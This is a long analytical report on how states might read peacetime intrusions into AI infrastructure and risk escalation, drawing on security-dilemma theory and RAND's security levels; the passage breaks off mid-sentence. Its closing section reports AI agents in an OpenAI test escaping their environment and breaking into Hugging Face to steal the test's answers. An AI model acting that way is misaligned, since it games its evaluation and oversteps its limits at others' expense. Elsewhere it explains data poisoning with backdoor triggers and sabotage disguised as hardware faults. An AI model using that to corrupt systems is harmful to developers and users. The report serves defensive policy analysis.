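# How states interpret peacetime intrusions into AI infrastructure, and the risk of escalation

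## AI infrastructure, espionage and the security dilemma

AI infrastructure is the computers, data systems and software that organisations use to train AI models and run them for users. Suppose a government learns that a foreign intelligence service has spent several months undetected inside one company's training cluster, the large group of linked AI chips on which the company builds its models. The machines kept working and, as far as the company's engineers can tell, the intruders damaged nothing.

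The government has to work out who the intruders were and who sent them, what they wanted the access for, and how to respond. Each answer depends on the one before. Evidence that points to a particular intelligence service does not show whether that service was copying secrets or keeping a way in so that it could sabotage the cluster later. If the government thinks the intruders were spying, it can throw them out and protest, but if it thinks it has found the start of an attack, it has a reason to strike first.

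The case is hypothetical, but the defences of the leading US developers do not rule it out. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protection at that level may stop criminals but fail against a capable state. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

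It is also unclear how seriously states would take such an intrusion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds states' red lines on AI unclear and leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets ranked as the most important item.

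Peacetime here means that the two states are not in armed conflict with each other, though they may be bitter rivals or in a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) defines a crisis as a confrontation that threatens vital interests on both sides, leaves little time for a settlement and sharply raises the risk of war. Hackers who want to be useful in a crisis have to start months or years earlier. Their hidden access can therefore last from a quiet year into a tense one and look far more alarming by then, though they have done nothing new.

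### What states value in AI infrastructure

A training cluster trains a model as one job spread across many chips. While the job runs, the cluster holds the unfinished model and much of the code for the company's methods. A rival who stole those methods could save years of work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

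The data pipeline consists of the systems that collect, clean, store and deliver the data a model learns from. Data is one of the three main inputs to AI, along with computing power and algorithms, and a good collection takes time and money to assemble. A state might want to copy a rival's data or use it to learn what the rival is trying to build.

Training an AI model produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* says they "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without paying to train it.

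A model-serving system is the computers and software that run the finished model and answer users' requests. It holds a working copy of the weights and handles whatever users type, which may include business or government secrets. Its answers are also valuable, because a competitor can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, using accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies made a similar accusation against six China-based firms. Distillation is a borderline case of intrusion,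 since the requests can come through the same interface that paying customers use.

The risk is greater when AI infrastructure has military uses. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that train and serve military AI to the enemy airfields, silos and supporting facilities that states listed during the Cold War. Governments already treat the protection of AI as a counterintelligence matter. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called protecting AI's technological secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. He was announcing the arrest of an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device, though the charge concerned only the recording and did not allege work for a foreign power.

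Some official usage is broader. A US executive order of January 2025, available on govinfo, counted power plants and transmission lines for data centres as AI infrastructure. President Trump rescinded the order that July, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). The narrower sense, which excludes the electricity supply, fits this question better because attacks on power grids are an older problem that every industry shares.

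### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whatever its purpose. It is espionage if the intruder uses the access to copy or observe information without altering the system, and sabotage if they use it to degrade, corrupt or disable the system. Pre-positioning falls between the two and means gaining and keeping access now so that sabotage is possible later. The Pentagon calls this operational preparation of the environment. Its 2010 definition, which Buchanan and Cunningham quote, covers both looking for a system's weaknesses and taking steps to secure future access to it "during anticipated hostilities".

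The best-known examples are the Typhoon campaigns, intrusions into US networks that the US government attributes to China. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* describes their aim as gaining access to civilian infrastructure that American forces depend on, and keeping the ability to disrupt it to delay those forces in a crisis.

Intruders who plan to spy and intruders who plan to sabotage a system later behave much alike for most of an operation. Both break in, map the system and try to stay unnoticed. An operation's purpose can also change without any outward sign. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and turned to attack later. The government in the opening example therefore cannot tell from an undamaged cluster whether the intrusion was espionage or pre-positioning, and its investigators need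 other evidence to judge intent.

The same two authors hold that a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope passes a threshold that at least one side considers significant. One state can therefore cross a threshold without knowing that the other has set it. Escalation is deliberate when a state means to cross the threshold, for instance by disabling a cluster as a warning. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. For example, spies might enter a cluster to copy research, and the victim might take them for saboteurs.

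Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody intended. Buchanan mentions a possible trigger in a Defense One interview, *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*. Syria temporarily lost its internet connection in 2012, and Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked files of the US National Security Agency (NSA), attributed the outage to an operator's mistake during an espionage operation. Buchanan does not vouch for the details. No escalation followed, but if Snowden's account is true, it shows how such an accident can happen.

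Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish deliberate from inadvertent escalation differently, by the motive of the state that discovers the intrusion. They call escalation inadvertent if the threat from the intrusion itself leads that state to use force. They call it deliberate if the state has other political or strategic reasons to fight and would otherwise have ignored the intrusion. This test is useful in real cases because a government that wants a pretext for force can readily find an intrusion to cite.

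### The security dilemma and Buchanan's argument

John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s developed the idea of the security dilemma. A state that feels insecure builds up its defences. Other states cannot be sure that the new forces are only for defence, so they respond, and everyone may end up less safe. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and when nobody can tell offensive from defensive preparations. Buchanan gave an example in the Defense One interview, saying that walls and towers frighten the neighbours less than bombers and tanks because walls cannot move.

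Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applies this logic to hacking. He argues from three premises that two states that do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither means the other harm.

He first argues that a missile can be designed, built and tested at home, but a hacker who wants to do serious, targeted damage usually needs access to the target in advance, to learn how it works and fit the tools to it. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months if not years of reconnaissance inside Iranian networks and would have been useless against North Korea's centrifuges. Crude attacks that flood a website with traffic need no such preparation, but they do little lasting harm. So a state that wants the option of a serious attack, even purely as a deterrent, must intrude in peacetime. The United States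 appears to have done so in a plan called Nitro Zeus, in which its hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems in case nuclear diplomacy failed (Kello, 2017, *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*).

The second, less obvious premise is that states also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan takes his main example from the Snowden files. The NSA's defenders were struggling against a group of Chinese hackers, code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR by the agency, and asked the NSA's own hackers for help. The NSA's hackers broke into five of the computers the group worked from and obtained its future targets, the source code of its tools and data on the weaknesses it was exploiting, all of which the defenders could use to block the next intrusion. Only a very advanced service may be able to do this, but Buchanan argues that other states probably need such intrusions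 more than the United States does, because its partnerships with telecommunications companies already let it watch a great deal of traffic without breaking into networks.

The third premise is that the victim finds any intrusion into an important network threatening, whatever its purpose. One reason is that the intruder may be able to do serious damage. Buchanan points out that the attacks that wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company required no more access than a defensive intrusion does. Another reason is that the victim often knows little about the intruder. In the classic dilemma, states doubted each other's intentions but had a fair idea of each other's weapons, whereas Kello notes that in cyberspace they often know neither. When a journalist asked Ash Carter, then US defence secretary, what Russian intruders in Pentagon networks had wanted,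 he replied in effect that he did not know, and that the priority was to get them out.

Together, the premises give each state reasons to intrude and each victim reasons to fear the worst, but they apply unevenly to AI infrastructure. The first premise matters if states want the option to sabotage a rival's training, as the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thesis predicts. The second is weaker here because a training cluster contains little about a rival's hackers, although inspecting the rival's next model might show what hacking tools the rival will soon have. How far the third applies depends on whether the victim regards the cluster as a vital national asset or as one company's property.

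### Objections to the argument

The fullest criticism appears in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of the book with Buchanan's reply. Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers, accepts that states have strong reasons to intrude on each other, but he calls the step from there to escalation "a logical leap". States that have suffered serious hacking have done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. High stakes can also make a state more willing to concede, if the intrusion reveals that it would lose a war. Lindsay adds that a failed attempt at sabotage exposes the intruder's access and ends the spying, so a service with a good source of secrets has a strong reason to avoid sabotage. He also thinks that a constant contest between spies may help to keep the peace, since each side learns what the other cares about.

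Buchanan conceded in 2018 that no state had answered a cyber attack with a physical strike. He based his case on two episodes in which officials misread an intrusion. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, American officials feared that an intrusion into military networks, later known as Solar Sunrise, was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. In the Moonlight Maze affair of the late 1990s, Russian spies copied material from unclassified US networks, and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Both episodes support the claim that victims misjudge intrusions, but neither led to the use of force, so they do not rebut Lindsay's objection as it applies to ordinary times. Buchanan still worries that leaders may be less restrained when a crisis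 is already under way. His later work with Cunningham is limited to that concern. They acknowledge that studies find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, and conclude only that the risk in a future crisis between the United States and China "cannot be dismissed".

Rebecca Slayton disputes the assumption that hackers hold the advantage over defenders. She argues that the balance varies between pairs of adversaries, and that a well-run network with no connection to the internet is a far harder target than an ordinary one. Buchanan agrees that the balance varies between pairs, and denies having claimed a general advantage for the attacker. He replies that a security dilemma requires only that policymakers believe in such an advantage, and that many do. Slayton had partly anticipated this reply. She argues that some of those beliefs come from agencies that want larger budgets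 and from security firms with products to sell, so the fear has domestic sources as well as foreign ones. Buchanan answers that competing firms often reach the same findings and that many researchers have no profit motive, but he does not address the point about agencies.

She also finds the definition of the dilemma too narrow, a point his reply does not address. States break into foreign networks for many economic, political and military reasons beyond protecting their own computers. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's centrifuges to slow its nuclear programme, and Chinese industrial spies seek commercial advantage. This objection is serious for AI infrastructure, because an intelligence service that copies model weights wants the model, and its government cannot plausibly claim self-defence. The victim may still mistake the theft for preparation for sabotage, but the case largely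 lacks the tragic element of the security dilemma, in which both states would prefer to be left in peace.

Nina Kollars and Kello think Buchanan's book gives too much weight to states. Skilled hackers may work for a government by day and for themselves at night, and Kollars argues that this makes it uncertain how closely a hacker is tied to the state that benefits, which the classic theory leaves out. She suspects that this uncertainty could restrain governments, which may hesitate to punish a state for what private hackers did. Kello fears instead that outsiders will garble the signals states send each other in a crisis. Buchanan welcomes research on private hackers but maintains that only states have some capabilities, such as the system built into China's national firewall that attacked GitHub in 2015. In the distillation cases of 2026, the accused were companies, so a government considering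 a response would first have to decide how far Beijing had supported them.

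## What access to training clusters, data pipelines and model-serving systems gives an intruder

What intruders can do depends on which system they have entered and whether they can change its contents or only read them. An owner who finds an intruder may learn what permissions they had well before anyone can judge what they wanted.

Spies and saboteurs share early steps such as obtaining a valid login or finding a weakness in the software, widening their permissions and arranging a way to return. RAND (2024) counted 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribing staff, entering the building and tampering with equipment from suppliers. A saboteur could use most of them too.

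Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that attack is a "lesser included case of espionage", meaning that an intelligence service able to enter a network, stay hidden and steal secrets already has most of what it needs to do damage there. This is plausible for crude damage, such as deleting files or halting a job. It is less plausible for subtle corruption, because permission to read a file does not include permission to alter it, and corrupting a model unnoticed requires a better understanding of the training process than copying the model does.

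### Training clusters

The most valuable thing in a training cluster is the unfinished model. Engineers save its current weights at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a failure. Stealing a checkpoint would save a thief a great deal of money. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

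Model weights are large files, however. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation, and that it is hard to move one out of a data centre unnoticed. An owner who monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the theft.

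Research methods are much easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that these methods are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Copying a short file may leave no more trace than an engineer's normal work.

An intruder can also learn how large a rival's project is and how far it has got. The cluster's records show how many chips a job uses, how long it has been running and how quickly the model is improving. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training job at the Chinese company as a sequence of up to five stages, from a small trial run to a final round of tuning. Anyone who can see the current stage can roughly estimate how much remains. A government worried that a rival is close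 to a breakthrough might want this information more than the model itself. But a spy who only watches progress has to stay for months while taking very little and changing nothing, which looks a lot like pre-positioning to an owner who discovers the intrusion.

A saboteur could stop a training job, destroy its checkpoints or disable the building's power and cooling. Public evidence that anyone has tried is weak. In April 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, released a report that TIME saw in redacted form. They said they had learned of two attacks from conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of a leading US technology company. In the other, attackers targeted a single component at a similar site and would have closed it for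 months if they had succeeded. Both accounts are second-hand, and TIME gives no company, attacker or date for either incident, so they remain unconfirmed.

The Harrises also claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They redacted the details, which may be responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the figure. When they reported weaknesses at OpenAI, citing a former researcher, the company replied that the claims appeared outdated.

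Confirmation is difficult partly because, according to IAPS, most AI companies have had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government, an assessment that a government would normally want to make for itself.

One prediction in the Gladstone report shows how easily an ambiguous event can look hostile. China makes most or all of the world's supply of some data-centre parts. The Harrises expect delivery times for generators, transformers and other equipment to "start to lengthen mysteriously", which they say will be a sign that China is diverting parts to its own sites. They also acknowledge that the building boom has already put many of these parts on back order for years. A late transformer is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but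 an official who had read the prediction might take it as confirmation.

### Sabotage that passes for malfunction

A saboteur who wants to delay a rival without provoking a response may only need to make the training job fail a little more often, or the model learn a little less well. Large clusters break down so often on their own that the owner might not suspect sabotage.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often failures interrupt training at Meta. In most large training systems, the job advances only while every chip is working, and when one fails they all go back to the last saved checkpoint. A job that Meta runs regularly on about 32,000 chips suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, but still made progress 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Meta's engineers attributed 78 per cent of 678 unexpected interruptions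 to hardware, most often faulty memory. Meta estimates that on 100,000 chips something fails every 18 minutes and the restart takes up to 10, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for useful work. It raised that share to 80 per cent by redesigning the system so that most of the cluster keeps going while the failed part recovers.

Against that background, a few extra failures a day would look like a bad batch of hardware.

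Some faults do not interrupt the job. In silent data corruption, a chip miscalculates without raising an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random memory errors. If that rate holds for AI chips, a cluster of 100,000 would contain about a hundred that sometimes miscalculate. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) says such events occur regularly in large training runs, and cites an older Google estimate of one every week or two during the training of Gemini.

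A single bad chip can affect the whole model. At each step, the chips pool the corrections they have calculated and apply the same update. Wan and colleagues explain that one wrong correction contaminates this shared update, which also hides where the error began. The job may appear to progress while the model has stopped improving, and Meta warns that the effects can take weeks or months to show. The size of the initial disturbance is not a reliable guide to how much harm it will do. Some errors fade as training goes on, while others bias later steps and leave lasting damage, according to *TrainSDC* (2026).

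Researchers study silent data corruption by causing it on purpose. The experiments in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), for example, introduced errors into models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters during training. This method is useful because artificial faults closely resemble real ones. For the same reason, a saboteur with deep access to a cluster could pass off deliberate errors as accidental faults.

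Investigators also have to consider accidental errors in software and data. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring system identified 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 in which the job froze, slowed down or behaved oddly without one. Frequently, the model's calculations return a value that is not a number. Wan and colleagues trace this to bad data, programming errors and faulty chips, and engineers can hardly tell these causes apart using log files alone. In one case they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible.

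Idle chips are expensive, so ByteDance designed its system to remove a whole group of suspect machines and restart quickly, without first establishing which machine was at fault or why. This is sensible engineering, but a company that works this way may wipe and reuse machines that an investigator would later want to examine.

Some tests can help identify physical defects, which stay with the machine. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, although each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the only visible symptom was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters. Salpekar and colleagues also describe a tool that repeats a calculation on a server and checks whether the results match. If a fault ends when engineers replace the server, the most likely explanation is a bad part, unless someone tampered with the part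 before delivery.

If a fault recurs when the same software runs on healthy machines, the cause is probably in the code. Even then, an employee's mistake is more likely than sabotage. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, its own engineers' code caused 41 of 62 memory-access errors. To tell a bug from sabotage, investigators need a reliable record of who changed the code and from where. RAND recommends that companies regularly compare their systems with a known good version and, at higher levels of protection, use hardware to stop intruders from rewriting the logs.

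A government can also make the opposite error and mistake a malfunction for sabotage. Meta's engineers never found the cause of seven of the 678 interruptions, about 1 per cent. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that fails every 18 minutes would have five or six unexplained failures in an ordinary week. Nobody pays them much attention until the owner discovers a foreign spy in the network. The spy's government may then truthfully deny having damaged anything, but the owner will have months of unexplained crashes that seem to prove otherwise.

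### Data pipelines

An intruder in a data pipeline can see what data a model will be trained on. Developers adjust the mix of data during training to strengthen particular abilities. ByteDance, for instance, adds high-quality mathematics, science and programming material in the middle stages of its training runs. The mix can reveal a company's priorities months before it releases anything. If the data includes military or intelligence material, the intruder may also learn what a government intends to use the model for.

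Saboteurs can delete or scramble training data, which the owner will probably notice, or they can poison it by adding or altering examples so that the finished model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. A poisoned model may be worse at some task. It may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt includes a particular trigger.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested developers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,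 on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents trained a model to answer with gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. Including repeats and variations in the amount of clean data, the team trained 72 models in this part of the work.

The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. One hundred did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

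The result makes poisoning look easier than before, but gibberish is one of the easier behaviours to instil. The researchers left open whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, or for bigger models. Meta's two-trillion-parameter model is about 150 times the size of the largest they tested. They also noted that an outsider still has to get the documents into the training set. An intruder who can write to the data pipeline can add them directly, so the study is more worrying for this case than for someone who can only post material online.

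Poisoned training data may go undiscovered for months. A company collects data before it starts training, training can take months, and ordinary tests will not reveal a backdoor unless they include the input that triggers it. By the time a user comes across the behaviour by chance, the company may have deleted the records of who handled the data. The company's government would then have to judge an act that took place in a different political climate, perhaps before the current crisis began.

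It may also be unclear whether an intrusion occurred. RAND observes that developers often gather training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so much of it is outside their exclusive control. Someone who publishes misleading text on a website that a developer later copies has not entered any computer without permission, but the effect on the model could be the same as if a spy had altered the training files.

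Developers pay contractors to write and grade examples for their models, which extends access to people at outside firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not alter data or take model weights or customer data. The incident shows that people at a supplier can gain more access than the developer intended, and that the developer may be slow to notice.

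The best evidence for distinguishing data theft from data poisoning is a record of what the data looked like when the company collected it. Theft only requires copying files, whereas poisoning requires adding or changing something. Comparing the files with the original record will show any changes made since, but it will miss poison that was already in the data when the company collected it. Accidents also make poisoning harder to identify, because bad data is common and engineers routinely skip a troublesome batch without asking how it got there.

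### Model-serving systems

Model-serving systems are the most exposed of the three because customers expect to reach them over the internet at any hour. RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. An intruder who gets far enough into either a serving system or the training cluster can steal the model's weights.

Users' messages are the kind of material foreign intelligence services already collect, and may have little to do with AI. A spy may want one ministry's drafts or one defence contractor's source code. The users affected may also live in a third country, whose government will judge for itself how serious the intrusion was.

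If a saboteur shuts down a model-serving system, users will notice within minutes. Altering the system's answers is harder to notice and could do more harm if soldiers, doctors or programmers rely on them. Malfunctions can cause similar symptoms. Meta reports that silent errors in the chips that run its models can give thousands of users wrong results and bypass rules meant to protect privacy. Large deviations are fairly easy to catch, but small ones can occupy hundreds of engineers.

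An operator can distill a model without breaking in, by opening accounts as a customer would and asking the model a very large number of questions. The aim is to understand the model's reasoning as well as to capture its outputs, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The operator never obtains the weights, so the imitation may not match the original in every respect, but it can save a great deal of research. Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation, as well as the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

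The company cannot identify the operator from any single request, because a legitimate business may also send thousands of questions about programming or mathematics. RAND recommends capping the number of answers that one set of credentials can obtain, but an operator with enough accounts can stay below the cap on each. The company therefore has to look for coordination between supposedly unrelated accounts. Even if it finds coordination, it may misjudge the accounts' purpose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists who also used ordinary access to its Claude models, but for help hacking other targets.

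Distillation costs a developer money and may cause its country to lose a technological lead. But customer access does not let anyone change the model, read other users' messages or leave behind a way to disable the service later. A government that treated distillation as preparation for sabotage would be wrong about what the access allows, whatever the operator's motives. An intruder on the servers behind the customer interface may be able to do these things, so a government could be right to treat that intrusion as preparation for sabotage.

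### The three systems compared

The table shows how intrusions differ once the intruder has access to the systems themselves. The last row lists distillation as a form of espionage, although its operators skip the early steps that the other intrusions share.

| System | What a spy could learn | What a saboteur could damage | Early steps they share | Traces that help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
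| Training cluster | Weights, research code, the scale and progress of a project | The speed of the job, the quality of the model, checkpoints, equipment | Obtaining a login, mapping the cluster, widening permissions, keeping a way back | Large outgoing transfers suggest theft; unauthorised changes to code or settings, or faults that follow the software between machines, suggest sabotage |
| Data pipeline | Data sources, the mixture of subjects, planned abilities and uses | The accuracy of the data, and through it the behaviour of a future model | Entering through the developer or a supplier, finding where the data sits and who can change it | Copied but unchanged files suggest theft; differences from the original record suggest poisoning |
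| Model-serving system | Users' messages, weights, and the model's behaviour through distillation | Availability, the reliability of answers, safeguards | Entering the servers behind the customer interface, mapping them, widening permissions | Bulk reading of messages or weights suggests theft; changed software or answers suggest sabotage; coordinated questioning by many accounts suggests distillation |

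These traces are more useful for detecting sabotage that has already begun than for ruling out future sabotage. Write access is a warning sign of sabotage, but spies often gain it too, because one administrator account may allow both reading and writing.

### RAND's security levels and the ratings of December 2026

An intruder's chance of getting this far depends on the defences. RAND published the most widely used scale for rating them in 2024, after interviewing about thirty experts from government, security firms and AI companies. It defined each of the five levels by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

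Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who will not spend much effort on any one target. A system at level 3 can probably withstand organised criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. Level 5 is meant to withstand the handful of operations that those agencies give top priority.

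RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. At level 5, the company must also keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when using them to serve customers. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to get there. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

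RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard.

The scale also covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left attacks on a model's integrity and availability, including data poisoning, out of its study, so a company could score well and still be easy to sabotage. Some measures, such as careful control of logins, protect against both theft and sabotage, but limiting how fast data can leave a building does not stop an intruder from corrupting the data or models inside it.

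Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level, Gupta reports. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly estimates that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. The speaker stressed that companies do not publish this information.

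Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its systems is serious. The company says it deliberately limits what it reveals about its defences, so an outside assessor could easily miss some of them. Khaleej Times reports that RAND did not respond to requests for comment. Newsit reports that OpenAI said it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them. Neither company has published evidence that would establish its exact level of protection.

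In a risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against state hackers using advanced methods and against sophisticated insiders, and it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the model weights, all of which could slow research. That gives competing companies a reason to delay these measures.

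The security level also affects what a government can infer about who an intruder is. If a company fully meets level 3, an outsider who reaches its weights has got past defences built to stop criminal gangs, so a state becomes a more likely suspect. If the company falls short of level 3, as Rosen believes, a gang or a disgruntled employee could also have reached them.

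## Working out who was responsible

Even if investigators are confident that no criminal gang could have got past the company's defences, they still have to find out which state's hackers did, and whether that state's leaders knew. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion and who is responsible for it, involves three questions: which machines the intrusion came from, which people or organisation controlled those machines, and, if the operators have ties to a state, whether its government ordered the intrusion, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. Investigators can be nearly certain which machines were used while still guessing at the government's role.

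In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than a problem that is either solvable or not. Technical staff reconstruct how the intrusion worked. Other analysts combine those findings with what they know about possible culprits and the political situation. Leaders then decide whom to hold responsible, and how hard they push for an answer depends on the political stakes. In a crisis, a government will put more people on the question because the stakes are higher, but those people will have less time to answer it.

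### Machines, operators and governments

Investigators trying to identify the machines start with the victim's records, which show the network addresses that connected, the accounts that logged in and any programs the intruder left behind. With good logs, they may finish a first pass in hours or days. The trail is easy to falsify because intruders seldom connect from their own computers. They rent servers under false names or work through a stranger's hijacked machine, in which case the last address in the victim's logs belongs to somebody innocent. Tracing the intruder beyond that address requires help from the machine's owner, who may be abroad, or from an intelligence service that can break in, as the NSA did with the Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR.

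Hackers' habits tend to reveal who they are, so investigators compare an intrusion's code, servers, working hours, language and choice of targets with those of earlier intrusions. They also look for slips, such as a hacker logging in to a personal account. This can take weeks or months, because one intrusion seldom contains enough evidence for a comparison.

Intruders can also plant false flags, meaning evidence intended to make investigators blame someone else. When malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018, part of the code appeared to match the tools of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that someone had forged the match. Within weeks, US officials told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack, but the Justice Department did not charge any Russian officers over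 it until October 2020. Copied code is unlikely to mislead investigators in the long run, because they can check it against intercepted messages, informants' reports and years of further research. It can still be effective in a crisis, when it only has to mislead the victim's government until that government makes a decision.

Most evidence of a government's role comes from intercepted orders, payments, employment records and informants, rather than from the victim's computers. It may take years to gather, and a government that has it may refuse to publish it for fear of losing the source. A state can hide its role without forging evidence, by hiring contractors or by tolerating criminals as long as they choose convenient targets. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction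 or control. Tolerating criminals does not meet that test, though it may breach other obligations.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to a system of AI agents, software that takes many actions by itself to complete a task.

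By then the company knew a lot about how the intrusion had worked. Its staff had used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They knew that the agents had worked from many short-lived computing environments and had passed commands through public services. They had separated real damage from what they took for decoys, and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets.

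Hugging Face did not know which AI model the agents ran on. It thought the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not name an operator or a state.

Both guesses about the model were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, which it had been testing at the time. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. They used credentials left exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging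 Face's systems.

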